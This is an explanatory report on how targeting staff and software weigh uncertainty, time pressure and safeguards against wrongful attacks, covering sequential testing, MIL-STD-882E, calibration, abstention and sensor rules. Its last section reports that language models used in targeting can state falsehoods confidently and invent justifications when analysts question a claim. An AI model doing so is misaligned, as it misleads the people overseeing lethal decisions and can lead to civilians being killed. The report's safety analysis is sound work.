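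*Deontological Distinction in War (2019)* accepts the idea of a threshold but replaces reasonable belief with a preponderance of the evidence, which lawyers usually understand as a probability over 50%. It argues that relying on what soldiers believe creates conceptual and practical problems. It also rejects the extra weight Haque gives to killing over letting die, on the grounds that this counts the same moral consideration twice. It argues that even without double counting, the weight should be small because combatants have special duties to protect one another.

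Schmitt and Schauss prefer straightforward balancing. They point out that the law on proportionality already requires decision-makers to weigh civilian harm against military advantage, and they see no reason to treat doubt about a target's identity differently. They also object to importing philosophical principles into the law.

The weak point in their analogy is that proportionality concerns people whom the attacker expects to harm while aiming at something else, whereas in a misidentification the attacker aims at the civilian. If killing someone deliberately requires a stronger justification than killing them as a side effect, as Haque holds, then a rule for side effects does not automatically extend to the choice of target. Anyone who rejects that moral distinction has much less reason to require a minimum level of certainty in addition to weighing the risk of misidentification against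 the military advantage.

For software, the two approaches give different answers when weighing the harms favours attacking someone who is probably not a lawful target. If weighing the harms gives a threshold of 9% and the required minimum is 50%, the approaches disagree about everyone whose probability of being a lawful target falls between those figures. A missile defence system faces the same conflict only when the object could be something harmless with people aboard. If the object is either a missile or debris, a 9% threshold may be acceptable because a mistaken shot would hit only debris, but if it might be an airliner, the crew needs a rule for when the chance of killing its passengers is too high.

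## When is it better to wait for more information?

The cost-based threshold leaves out the option of looking again. A second look may expose a mistake, but the launcher may drive off or the missile may arrive in the meantime. The mathematics of this choice developed from a wartime question about testing guns.

### Stopping a test early

*A Review of Sequential Analysis* (Wojton, Medlin and colleagues, 2020) traces the question to Captain Garret Schuyler of the US Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, who was studying the chance that anti-aircraft fire would hit a dive bomber flying straight at the gun. He wanted a rule set in advance for when testers could stop early. According to *The mathematical management of uncertainty in Britain and America*, inspectors already felt justified in cutting tests short when the result looked clear, and the Navy wanted to know whether this was legitimate.

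Coleman's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* quotes Friedman's own account. A standard comparison of two shells might require 1,000 paired firings, but Schuyler objected that a seasoned officer could often see after a few hundred rounds that one shell was plainly better. Friedman and his colleague Allen Wallis could not turn this observation into a rule, so they took it to the statistician Abraham Wald. In a passage reproduced in Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020), Wallis recalled that Wald first guessed that tests that could stop early would be weaker than the existing ones. A day later, Wald phoned to report the opposite. The National Defense Research Committee thought the results useful enough to keep them from the enemy for a time.

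Wald's sequential probability ratio test works by multiplying together the likelihood ratios of all the observations so far. If the product rises above an upper bound, the user accepts one hypothesis, such as "hostile". If it falls below a lower bound, the user accepts the other. Anywhere in between, the user takes another observation. The bounds follow from the error rates that the user will tolerate:

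upper bound = (1 − miss rate) / false alarm rate

lower bound = miss rate / (1 − false alarm rate)

Suppose a ship's crew will accept calling 0.1% of harmless objects hostile and missing 5% of threats. The upper bound is then 0.95/0.001 = 950, and the lower bound is about 0.05. If 95% of threats eventually produce evidence strong enough to reach the upper bound, so do 95%/950, or 0.1%, of harmless objects.

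The crew's sensor checks the object every two seconds. Each reading is positive with probability 0.8 if the object is a threat and 0.3 if it is not. A positive reading multiplies the odds that the object is a threat by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.67, and a negative reading multiplies them by 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29.

| Looks so far | Time | Likelihood ratio | What the crew does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 negative | 6 seconds | 0.02 | Declares "harmless" |
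| 5 positive | 10 seconds | 135 | Looks again |
| 7 positive | 14 seconds | 959 | Declares "hostile" |
| 8 positive, 1 negative | 18 seconds | 730 | Looks again |
| 10 positive, 2 negative | 24 seconds | 1,484 | Declares "hostile" |

Even in the best case, then, a declaration of "hostile" takes seven looks. Srivastava, Plarre and Bullo (2009), in *Randomized Sensor Selection in Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, give a formula for the average, which divides the logarithm of the ratio that the test must reach by the amount that a typical look adds. Starting from even odds, a real threat requires

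(0.95 × ln 950 + 0.05 × ln 0.05) / (0.8 × ln 2.67 + 0.2 × ln 0.29) ≈ 12 looks

or 24 seconds. A harmless object requires about five. A crew that fixed the number of looks in advance would need 21, or 42 seconds, to achieve the same error rates.

*An Information Theoretic Analysis of Sequential Decision-Making* (2015) describes Wald's test as optimal, meaning it has the shortest average decision time for a given reliability. The formulas are exact only if the ratio lands right on a bound. In the example, a single look moves the ratio a long way, so it usually overshoots the bound, and the true average is a little above 12.

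### Ten seconds instead of twenty-four

If the missile is ten seconds from the last point at which the crew can fire, the crew gets five looks, and even five positive looks fall far short of 950. The crew can still choose a rule for those five looks, but every rule involves a trade-off.

| Rule after five looks | Threats engaged | Harmless objects engaged |
|---|---|---|
| Fire if all 5 are positive | 33% | 0.2% |
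| Fire if at least 4 are positive | 74% | 3% |
| Fire if at least 3 are positive | 94% | 16% |

The last rule comes close to the original target for misses, but under it the crew would attack about 160 times as many harmless objects as it was willing to accept. The first rule keeps wrongful attacks fairly rare but misses two in three threats. Reading the display more skillfully can't solve this problem, because the sensor hasn't yet supplied the evidence. The crew must either accept a higher risk of one of these errors or hold fire.

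Taking more looks can also lead to more mistaken engagements if the crew fires at the first positive result. Under that rule, it would engage 83% of harmless objects within ten seconds. Wojton and colleagues describe the same problem in weapons testing, where analysts who repeatedly examine their data without accounting for the repetition can reach wrong conclusions.

### What is another look worth?

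Wald's bounds are calculated from fixed tolerable error rates and don't include the loss from taking each look. Coleman describes a version that does. At each moment, the decision-maker compares the expected losses from accepting one hypothesis, accepting the other, and looking again. The expected loss from looking again is the loss from the look itself plus the expected loss from deciding well afterwards. A look's value of information is how much it reduces the expected loss, before counting the loss from the look itself.

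Take a parked vehicle that analysts are 97% sure is a launcher, and let a wrongful attack count as a loss of 20 and a miss as a loss of 1. The threshold is about 95%, so they could attack. The expected loss is 0.03 × 20 = 0.6. But a drone could make another pass, with the same reliability as the sensor above, and the staff would attack after a positive result and hold fire after a negative one. That lowers the expected loss to

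0.03 × 0.3 × 20 + 0.97 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.374

The pass is worth 0.226 even though the analysts had already cleared the threshold. Waiting for it is still better as long as the chance that the vehicle drives off first is below about 38%.

When analysts are only 80% sure, one positive pass raises their certainty to 91%, which is still too low to attack. A single pass therefore can't change the decision and has no value on its own. Two positive passes would raise certainty to 97%, which is high enough, so a planner who assesses passes one at a time will give up too soon. *When to Stop?* (Reches, 2011) proves that computing the best time to decide can be NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly, so practical systems have to approximate.

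The risk that a target will escape is a reason to attack sooner only when the evidence already justifies an attack. In the 80% case, the staff would not attack on the present evidence anyway, so if the vehicle leaves while they wait, they are no worse off than if they had decided to hold fire. The only drawback of waiting is that they cannot use the drone elsewhere.

The numbers are very different for an incoming missile. Suppose failing to fire at a real missile counts as a loss of 10, a wrongful attack counts as a loss of 1, and the crew thinks it 50% likely that the object is a missile. One negative look lowers that to 22%, still above the 9% threshold for firing, so the crew would fire whatever the look showed. Two negative looks would lower it to 7.5% and change the decision, but the option of taking both looks reduces the expected loss by only 0.045. Waiting four seconds for them makes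 sense only if the delay adds less than about one percentage point to the chance that a real missile gets through.

*When is Information Sufficient for Action* (Atkinson, Kress and Lange, 2016) studies a case between these extremes. A target hides in one of several places while unreliable intelligence arrives, and the searcher can strike the most likely place at any time. Striking too early hits the wrong place, while waiting too long lets the target carry out its plot or disappear. The problem has the same structure as the launcher calculation, except that here the intelligence keeps coming and the searcher must decide again after each report.

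### How a deadline changes the bounds

With a fixed deadline, the decision-maker can work backwards from the last moment. No further look is possible then, so the usual threshold applies, based on the harm each kind of error would do. One look earlier, it is worth continuing only if the final look could change the decision and improve it enough to justify waiting for it. The same reasoning applies at each earlier look, back to the first.

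Suppose that wrongly attacking and wrongly holding fire are equally bad, as in the case of the ship and the possible airliner, and that each look adds danger equal to 2% of the harm of a wrong decision. With the sensor from the example, the crew should fire without looking again once its certainty reaches the following level.

| Looks still available | Certainty at which to fire |
|---|---|
| 3 | 90% |
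| 2 | 88% |
| 1 | 76% |
| 0 | 50% |

The evidence required for an attack falls as time runs out because there is less to gain by waiting. However, it never falls below the threshold set by how bad a wrongful attack is compared with a miss. If a wrongful attack is 20 times as bad, the last figure in the table would be 95%, and a crew that had reached only 90% when time ran out should hold fire.

Wojton and colleagues report that, under the American military's handbook on reliability testing, planners should schedule a sequential test for the maximum time it could be allowed to take, not the time it is expected to take. Similarly, a crew whose procedures assumed the 24-second average would often run out of time on a real threat.

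All of this assumes that the crew knows how reliable its sensor is and how common threats are. *Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping* (Auster, Che and Mierendorff, 2022) models a decision-maker who doesn't know the probabilities and guards against the worst plausible ones. When the uncertainty is modest, they keep looking for too long. When it is high, this caution can make them stop too early, partly to limit how much they overextend the search later.

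### When more looks add little

Adding up evidence from repeated looks is only as reliable as the assumption that the errors in each look are independent, which Srivastava and colleagues make in their formulas. Two kinds of dependence violate this assumption, and waiting helps with only one of them.

Glare, sea clutter or a bad viewing angle can last for several seconds, so one look may repeat the previous result. If that happens half the time, seven positive looks have a likelihood ratio of about 19, instead of the 959 they would have if each look were independent. More time helps in this case, but it would take 20 positive looks in a row, or 40 seconds, to reach 950.

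Lookalikes are a worse problem because more looks cannot distinguish them from threats. Suppose the sensor reacts to one in ten harmless objects exactly as it would to a threat. The other nine trigger it less often, so the average false alarm rate is still 0.3 and an ordinary test of single looks would not reveal the problem. Seven positive looks then have a likelihood ratio of about 10. Further looks can never raise it above 10, because a tenth of harmless objects trigger the sensor as often as threats do. A crew that still uses the formula for independent looks will declare nearly all the lookalikes hostile, and its false alarm rate will be close to 10% instead of the planned 0.1%.

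This also limits a result from Srivastava and colleagues about choosing between sensors. They show that, however many sensors are available, a decision-maker testing two hypotheses needs at most two of them to minimise the average decision time. A sensor's usefulness depends on how much evidence it supplies per second. A sensor that takes ten seconds and is right 95% of the time supplies evidence about a real threat at almost exactly the same rate as the two-second sensor above. The comparison does not hold if a decoy fools one sensor but not the other.

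### How people make the trade-off

Psychologists use nearly the same mathematics to describe quick human choices. In evidence-accumulation models, noisy evidence builds up until it reaches one of two bounds. The person's choice depends on which bound it reaches, and their response time depends on how long that takes. The best known of these models is the drift-diffusion model, which Srivastava and colleagues note is Wald's test in continuous time and describes human performance well in simple tasks with two options. Someone who wants to be more accurate sets the bounds further apart and takes longer to choose.

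What are people trying to achieve when they set their bounds? A common answer in this research, which *Optimizing sequential decisions in the drift-diffusion model* (2018) formalises, is the largest number of correct decisions per unit of time:

reward rate = probability of being correct / (decision time + delay before the next decision)

Maximising the reward rate would be a poor goal for a targeting staff, though it may suit a laboratory task in which all errors are equally serious. For example, an analyst might be able to review a target in 20 seconds and be right 90% of the time, or take ten minutes and be right 99% of the time. The reward rate strongly favours the quick method, which gives 162 correct decisions an hour compared with about six for the slow one. But the quick method also gives 18 wrong decisions an hour, compared with about one every 17 hours for the slow method.

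*Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (2015) cites studies in which people's slower choices tend to be less accurate under normal conditions but more accurate when experimenters reward speed. The first result doesn't show that thinking longer makes choices worse, because hard cases take longer and people may also settle for less evidence as time passes. *A martingale analysis of first passage times of time-dependent Wiener diffusion models* (2015) works out how such a falling threshold for evidence would affect response times, but leaves open whether people account for changes between stages of a decision when they set their thresholds. Quick choices are equally hard to interpret, since the person may have found the case obvious or seen no point in looking further.

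The rival account of expert judgement is recognition-primed decision-making, which the psychologist Gary Klein developed by studying experienced commanders. According to Ogîgău-Neamțiu (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence*, experts match a situation to ones they have seen before, which suggests a single course of action. They imagine carrying it out and take it if it seems workable, rather than weighing a list of alternatives. The method is fast, but it depends on relevant experience and can fail when a situation differs from the familiar pattern in an important but hard-to-see way.

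Accumulation models and Klein's account disagree about what extra time is for. In an accumulation model, a person uses it to collect more evidence about hypotheses they already have. In Klein's account, an expert uses it to imagine how the chosen action might go wrong, and in doing so may notice that the hypothesis was wrong from the start. The accumulation model seems closer to an operator deciding whether a radar return is real, and Klein's account to a commander deciding what is going on in a village. The accounts also overlap, since experience could allow an expert to extract a higher likelihood ratio from each observation. Schuyler's seasoned ordnance officer relied on this kind of recognition, and Wald worked out when the evidence was strong enough to stop.

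Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that armed forces should cultivate trained intuition of this sort in people who use systems they can't inspect, because no rule can list every morally relevant feature of a situation. Their argument is philosophical and includes no measurements of how well intuition works at speed. A decoy that copies the familiar pattern defeats recognition for much the same reason that it defeats repeated looks from one sensor.

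### Are faster decisions better?

Much military thinking about speed goes back to Colonel John Boyd, who described combat as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting (making sense of what was observed), deciding and acting. In Boyd's view, whoever completes the cycle faster gains a decisive advantage, because the opponent is always reacting to a situation that has already changed. Ogîgău-Neamțiu points out that orienting is the hardest and most important step, and asks whether a faster cycle makes up for orienting less well.

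Boyd's argument is about beating an opponent who is also moving, so it applies well to missile defence, where the enemy sets the deadline. If better software saves the crew in the earlier example four seconds in detecting and displaying the object, the crew gets seven looks instead of five and can declare the object "hostile" at the original standard. Speed also helps against a mobile launcher, and a shorter gap between the last look and the impact leaves less time for civilians to walk into the area. None of this applies to a building that has been in a target folder for two years. Attacking it an hour sooner rarely gains much, and that hour could be used to get a fresh image.

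Faster software leaves more time for checking only if it saves more time than its own output takes to check. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) raises this doubt about nuclear early warning, where a missile typically arrives less than 30 minutes after launch. Supporters hope that processing sensor data faster will give leaders more time to think. But a false alarm could start a nuclear war, so someone must verify the machine's warning, and if nobody can see how the system reached it, verification may take longer than the time the machine saved. The argument is plausible but not backed by timings. Leaders have to verify warnings from older systems too, so only the extra checking an opaque system requires should count against it.

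In deliberate targeting, the attacker mostly sets its own pace, so it can choose how to use any time it saves. Suppose a team has 60 hours of analyst time a day and spends five hours developing each target and one hour checking it, which yields ten targets a day. If software cuts development to one hour, the team can either check each of its ten targets for five hours or keep checking for one hour and produce 30 targets. If the error rate stays at, say, 5%, the second option raises the expected number of wrongful attacks from one every two days to three every two days.

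At a 5% error rate, the second option also hits nearly three times as many real targets, which counts in its favour if those targets would otherwise kill people. But staff normally attack the most valuable and best-documented targets first. The additional 20 come from further down the list, so each is likely to be worth less and to have weaker evidence behind it, which would push the error rate above 5%.

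The closest public example of saved time being used for more attacks comes from Gaza, and it rests on anonymous Israeli sources who spoke to the magazines +972 and Local Call. According to Amoroso and colleagues, these sources said the military went from 50 targets a year to 100 a day after it automated target generation, and complained that superiors judged them by how many targets they produced. One said he typically spent about 20 seconds on a person the software had marked, just to make sure the target was male. If about half of civilians are male, that check has a likelihood ratio of about 2, lower than that of a single positive look from the ship's sensor.

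Amoroso and colleagues call this an induced shortage of time, to distinguish it from the shortage caused by a missile's speed. In *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, an opinion piece for the Canadian think tank CIGI, Marijan makes the related argument that when a military associates success with the speed and number of its attacks, deliberation shrinks and mistakes spread faster. She doesn't measure either effect. The time from detection to attack can fall whether people check targets more or less, so testing her claim would require knowing how long people spent reviewing each target before and after the software arrived, and how many proposals they rejected.

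## How are targeting systems designed to prevent catastrophic errors?

When nobody has time to check a targeting system's output properly, safety depends on what engineers did beforehand. They can make dangerous errors less likely, program the software to withhold answers it can't support, or restrict where and when the system operates. They also have to decide which errors to put the most effort into preventing.

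### Grading a hazard

American military programmes grade hazards using the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E. The standard defines risk as the combination of a possible mishap's severity and its probability. A mishap that could kill someone or cause losses of $10 million or more is "catastrophic", and one that could put three people in hospital is "critical".

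| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

An air defence battery might mistake a friendly aircraft for a hostile one. A mistaken shot could kill the aircrew, so the hazard is catastrophic. If engineers judge that such a shot is likely at some time in the battery's life, the probability is "occasional" and the risk is high. They might then add an interlock that blocks firing when the aircraft's transponder returns a valid friendly code. If the error is now unlikely but still possible, the probability falls to "remote" and the risk to serious. Even at "improbable", which generally means less than one in a million, the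 risk is medium.

The standard also ranks the remedies. Engineers should first try to eliminate the hazard, for example with a mechanical stop that keeps the launcher from pointing into a corridor reserved for friendly aircraft. If they can't, they should alter the design to reduce the risk, and then add devices that interrupt the accident, such as the interlock. Warnings come next, and procedures and training come last, including any instruction to the operator to double-check the screen. For catastrophic hazards, the Department of Defense advises against relying on procedures and training alone.

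The military can still use a system with a high risk grade, but someone with the right authority must formally accept the risk. If the risk is serious or high, a representative of the users must also agree. The matrix's top severity category, catastrophic, includes both killing one pilot and shooting down an airliner with 300 people aboard, even though the second would be far worse.

The 2012 edition still appears to be current, with one amendment from September 2023. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, reports that the amendment added a definition of civilian harm and an instruction for programmes to identify requirements for reducing it. She lists no changes to the severity or probability tables. The amendment came from a Pentagon action plan that called for features such as the ability to make a weapon safe, abort it after launch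 or adjust its explosive power. These features can limit the harm from a mistaken identification but do not make one less likely.

A working group later found 62 gaps in the standard. As of October 2024, the group had not decided whether to revise, replace or cancel it, according to *MIL-STD-882E* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024). The Department of the Air Force's safety supplement *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (May 2026) still cites the same edition.

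### How much does the software control?

Engineers can estimate how often a valve fails from records of similar valves, but the Department of Defense warns that they can't do this for a single software function because software is usually specific to its application. The standard therefore bases the amount of checking on both the severity of the worst outcome and how much control the software has. For the battery, whose worst outcome is catastrophic, the requirements are as follows.

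| What the software does | Category | What the programme must analyse |
|---|---|---|
| Fires, with no possibility of safe intervention | 1, autonomous | Requirements, architecture, design and code |
| Fires, but leaves time for an independent mechanism to intervene; or displays information on which an operator must act at once | 2, semi-autonomous | Requirements, architecture, design and code |
| Needs a person to complete the command, or informs critical decisions, with redundant and independent protections | 3, redundant fault tolerant | Requirements, architecture and design |
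| Informs decisions, but nobody has to act on it to avoid a mishap | 4, influential | Requirements and architecture |

All four categories also require in-depth safety testing. A fifth covers software with no effect on safety. If a programme skips the work for the autonomous battery, it must record the risk as high, and its manager must either pay for the work or seek formal acceptance of the risk.

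A developer has an incentive to claim category 3 on the grounds that a person approves every shot. But that category requires independent protections, and a person who sees only the software's display is hardly independent of it. If that person also has only seconds to respond, category 2 fits better, and the programme must analyse the code as well.

Analysing a neural network's code, though, reveals much less than analysing the code of older software. ARI, an American AI policy group, points out that air defence systems such as Aegis and Patriot follow explicit if-then rules, so engineers can trace why an input produced an output. A neural network's behaviour comes mostly from numbers it learned during training. A speaker at a 2023 conference of NDIA, a defence industry association, noted that MIL-STD-882E contained no guidance on machine learning. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E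 Compliance* (2025) adds that the standard does little to specify remedies for each level of risk. Engineers therefore have to choose the technical safeguards themselves.

### Confidence scores and abstention

The simplest safeguard is an accurate confidence score. To calibrate the score, engineers test the network on labelled images that it did not train on and compare its scores with how often it is right. If it is right 80% of the time when the score is 95%, they adjust the display to show 80%. The correction is reliable only while new images resemble the test images.

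*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle* (Shaya, 2026) measured how much a network's accuracy can change when scenes differ from those it was trained on. It used synthetic aperture radar images, which can be taken at night and through cloud, from *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), a dataset of 40 types of civilian vehicle. A network trained on two simple scenes was right 96.8% of the time on other images from those scenes, but only 22.8% of the time on images from three more cluttered ones. A confidence scale fitted to the simple scenes would be badly wrong for the cluttered ones unless the network's confidence scores happened to fall as steeply as its accuracy.

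One reason is that the network had partly learned to recognise the ground. When Shaya trained a network on images with the vehicle blanked out, it still identified the right vehicle 75.6% of the time in the familiar scenes, but only 6.9% of the time in the new ones. Training on the vehicle alone raised accuracy in the new scenes to 30.8%, so the background had been misleading the network. The older American MSTAR dataset of ten military vehicles has the same flaw. Networks score about 99% on it, and one still scored 73.3% when given only a thin frame of ground from the edge of each image.

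These figures do not measure how often such a network would cause a wrongful attack. Confusing two models of car matters much less than confusing a car with a launcher. But a network that associates launchers with the fields around them in photographs could make the more serious mistake too.

The next safeguard is abstention, in which the software declines to answer and refers the case to an analyst. Decision theory gives the range in which it should do so. Let a wrongful attack again count as a loss of 20 and a miss as a loss of 1, and suppose that referring a case costs 0.2 in time and effort, after which the analyst gets it right. With probability *p* that the object is a target, referral is best when

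20 × (1 − *p*) > 0.2 and *p* > 0.2

The software should then refer everything between 20% and 99%. If analysts are so busy that the penalty for referral is 0.9, the range shrinks to between 90% and 95.5%, and if the penalty is above about 0.95, the software should never refer. Abstention is therefore most useful in deliberate targeting and least useful when a missile is seconds away.

It also depends on the software estimating *p* reasonably well. Shaya simulated a reference library that was complete for 30 vehicle types but had no images of the other ten at the angle in use. When the nearest available images of those ten were from an angle 45 degrees away, the network identified them correctly only 9% of the time and classified 89.5% of their images as one of the 30 types. Its accuracy was higher, at 22.4%, when the library had no images of any vehicle at the angle in use. Apparently the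 network had learned to associate the look of that angle with the 30 types.

Shaya calls these errors confident misidentifications, but the published results include only the network's labels, not its confidence scores. The network had no "unknown" option, so it had to assign a known label to every input. The experiment shows why a system needs to be able to abstain, but it doesn't test whether a confidence threshold would have caught the errors.

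Shaya proposes a rule based on the radar's angle, which the system always has, rather than on the network's confidence. The system would compare that angle with the nearest library image of each candidate vehicle and refer the case to an analyst if the gap is large. In the experiments, average accuracy was 57% with a 15-degree gap, 39% with 30 degrees and 26% with 45. The rule must cover every vehicle that might plausibly be there. Checking only the vehicle that the network named would usually show no gap, because the network tends to name vehicles that the library holds at that angle. Shaya has not yet tested the rule.

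### A set of labels instead of one

Conformal prediction replaces a single label with a set of labels that should include the true one in a chosen share of cases, such as 95%. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Image Regression Models* (2026), a paper on fusion research, explains that the method works with any predictor, however opaque, and makes no assumption about the shape of the data's distribution.

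Suppose engineers have 999 labelled images that the network did not train on. For each one, they subtract the network's confidence in the correct label from 1. The 950th smallest result is 0.88, so the set for a new image contains every label with a confidence of at least 12%. An image that scores 70% for "launcher", 20% for "lorry" and 6% for "bus" produces the set "launcher or lorry", so staff know to look again. An image that scores 97% for "launcher" produces that label alone.

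The 95% is an average over all images, so it can hide a high error rate in a small group. If 2% of the vehicles on a road are ambulances, the software could label every ambulance "launcher" and still meet its target by covering 97% of the other vehicles. Engineers can prevent this by setting a separate cut-off for each type of vehicle, but this requires enough labelled images of ambulances.

The guarantee also holds only if new images come from the same conditions as the labelled ones. *Self-supervised conformal prediction for uncertainty quantification in Poisson imaging problems* (2025) warns that the sets can become inaccurate after a distribution shift, and that reliable true answers are often hard or impossible to obtain. Both problems are likely to be worse in war. Staff may never learn what a distant vehicle was, especially if nobody attacked it. The set also cannot include a type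 of vehicle that isn't among the network's labels.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Another safeguard is meant to detect images unlike anything in the training data. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, describes a common method that rejects an image if every known label gets a low score. This method fails when an unknown object gets a high score for some label, which often happens with images designed to deceive a network. Other methods examine the network's internal representation of the image.

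*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of one of these methods at US Navy and Air Force laboratories. The researchers trained 50 networks to recognise ten military vehicles from simulated radar images with heavy noise added. Each network turns an image into 256 numbers that give its position in an abstract space. The detector measures the distance from a new image to the nearest reference image in that space, and flags the new image if that distance is greater than it would be for 99% of familiar images. The results below are for the network that did best on the images used to tune the training.

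| Test images | Flagged as unfamiliar | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise as in training | 1.6% | 96.1% |
| Simulated, without the noise | 90.6% | 93.5% |
| Real radar images from similar angles | 32.1% | 87.2% |
| Real radar images from a steeper angle | 95.6% | 80.7% |
| Photographs of small objects | 100% | No correct label exists |

The detector was good at spotting unfamiliar images, but the network did not necessarily get those images wrong. Among the 1,345 real images from similar angles, withholding the network's answer for every flagged image would have stopped 96 wrong answers and 336 right ones, while letting 76 wrong answers through. The flag was somewhat informative, since the network was wrong about 22% of the flagged images and 8% of the others. But Rainey and colleagues conclude that the detector is not a good substitute for measuring accuracy. They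 tested small networks on small images, and the steep-angle set had only 114 images of two vehicles.

These results partly contradict ARI, which claims that neither the operator nor the system can flag wrong outputs in a new environment as they happen. A system can flag that the environment is new, but deciding what to do next is difficult because a commander who ignores every flagged image may lose most of the system's useful output on the first day in a new theatre.

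Adapting the network to new conditions while it is in use doesn't clearly solve this. *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy* (Li and Shelhamer, 2026) tested such methods on ordinary photographs. The methods had difficulty staying accurate on known objects while also rejecting unknown ones, and they included some unknown objects in the data they learned from.

A detector that searches a wide scene can also fail by not marking an unknown object at all. According to *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa et al., 2025), the usual tests hide these failures. In targeting, the missed object might be an unusual launcher, or a farm trailer full of people beside a correctly identified launcher.

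### Requiring sensors to agree

Designers can also require a second or third sensor to agree before the system classifies an object as a target. Suppose each sensor detects 90% of real targets and wrongly flags 10% of other objects, and that their errors are independent.

| Rule | Real targets flagged | Other objects flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 90% | 10% |
| Both of two sensors | 81% | 1% |
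| Either of two sensors | 99% | 19% |
| At least two of three | 97% | 3% |

Requiring two sensors to agree cuts false alarms tenfold but nearly doubles the share of real targets missed. Requiring any two of three sensors to agree produces fewer false alarms and fewer misses than a single sensor, so engineers often use this arrangement in other safety-critical equipment.

A rule that requires two sensors to agree can fail even when both work perfectly. The system first has to determine which reports refer to the same object, and on a crowded road the radar may detect a launcher while the camera shows the lorry behind it. The rule also makes it easier for the enemy to hide a target, since defeating one sensor is enough. It does not help against a decoy that fools both.

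### Limits on where, when and what

Some safeguards don't try to make the machine more accurate. They reduce the number of situations in which an error could kill someone.

Among other safeguards, Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, requires a weapon system to complete its engagements within a time frame and area consistent with what its commander and operators intend (January 2023 version, annotated by the Washington think tank CNAS, 2023). If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the directive doesn't cover decision support systems. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that commanders also set the time, place and context in which staff may use these systems.

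To enforce a limit on area, a targeting system compares the position of the weapon or target with a boundary on a map. The limit fails if the enemy interferes with satellite navigation, or if civilians move into the area after the boundary is drawn. A time limit reduces the chance that civilians will move in but doesn't eliminate it. A limit on target type is strongest when the weapon responds to something that few civilian objects produce, such as the signal of a particular military radar. A limit that depends on an image classifier's label will not stop an attack on a bus that the classifier has labelled "launcher".

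No-strike lists are even simpler, since software only compares coordinates. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)*, include database systems and automation for these lists among the ways engineers can support targeting. Software can check thousands of targets against a list without the errors that fatigue causes in people, but the list does not protect a clinic that nobody has entered. Ambulances and displaced families move, so a list of fixed coordinates cannot cover them.

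Age checks address records that were once correct but may now be out of date. If 2% of buildings in a city change their use each month, about 6% will have changed after three months and 38% after two years. The software has to measure a record's age from when someone last confirmed the relevant fact, such as the building's use. Otherwise, correcting a spelling mistake in a two-year-old file would make it look current even though nobody had checked the building. A new satellite image can also make a record look current when it shows an intact roof but not who is inside.

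ARI proposes that American law require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack. Commanders could waive the requirement, and it would not apply to time-critical defensive systems. Five seconds would prevent instant approval, but the ship's sensor in the earlier example could take only two looks in that time. Two positive looks multiply the odds that an object is a threat by about seven, which isn't much if few objects in the area are threats.

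The idea of having a machine apply the laws of war itself dates mainly from the late 2000s, when the American roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", named after the device that limits a steam engine's speed. It would check a robot's decision to fire before the weapon was used, and block any attack that broke a coded prohibition or that no coded obligation required. For any attack it allowed, it would then look for the weapon and aim that would do the least collateral damage. But the governor would rely on the robot's sensors and software for facts such as whether a person was a combatant. If the identification was wrong, it could apply every rule correctly and still permit a wrongful attack. Designers today use narrower versions of this idea, such as no-fire areas.

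### Which default is safe?

A targeting system needs a default action for when it loses its radio link, its sensors disagree or time runs out. For most deliberate attacks, the default should be to hold fire, because staff can usually try again. But when a ship is under missile attack, holding fire may get the crew killed. MIL-STD-882E covers both firing wrongly and failing to fire, because it defines a function as safety-critical if either its incorrect operation or its failure to operate would directly cause a serious mishap.

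The best default depends on what information the system still has after the failure. If it has lost all its evidence about an object, it can rely only on the base rate, which is the share of contacts that are missiles. Suppose again that failing to stop a missile is ten times as bad as a wrongful shot, so the system should fire when the probability of a missile is above 9%. On a quiet patrol where one contact in 1,000 is a missile, it should hold fire. During an attack where half the contacts are missiles, it should fire. If some of the other contacts in that attack could be airliners, the threshold rises to around 50%, and the two defaults are about equally bad.

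A single permanent default can't be safe, so commanders have to choose one for the situation and remember to change it back, which creates a new opportunity for error. The enemy may also try to trigger the default. Jamming a battery's link can disable it if it is set to hold fire when disconnected, or could make it shoot at whatever is passing if it is set to fire.

Designers can sometimes make the default a response that does little harm if the alarm is false. A ship can turn, launch decoys or jam the missile's guidance while the crew keeps checking whether the threat is real. These measures may not stop a missile, but they won't shoot down an airliner mistaken for a threat.

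The ability to abort has a similar benefit because a crew can launch before it is certain and keep checking during the flight. If a weapon flies for 30 seconds and can be aborted until five seconds before impact, the crew has another 25 seconds to check. This helps only if someone keeps looking and the weapon can still receive the command. If aborting means steering the weapon elsewhere, planners also need to choose an empty place beforehand.

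### What language models add

Large language models can summarise reports, answer questions about them and draft options for an attack. According to Rosen and Anderson-Samways, Anthropic's model Claude is reportedly part of the Maven Smart System. A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what should come next, so a false statement can read as smoothly as a true one. Staff can check an image classifier's confidence scores against results, but a language model's prose comes with no comparable score.

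CSET warns that these models can present wrong information confidently, invent justifications and make people more likely to accept a bad recommendation. Invented justifications are especially dangerous in a target file because an analyst who doubts a claim may ask for the reason and receive one that the model made up to fit the claim.

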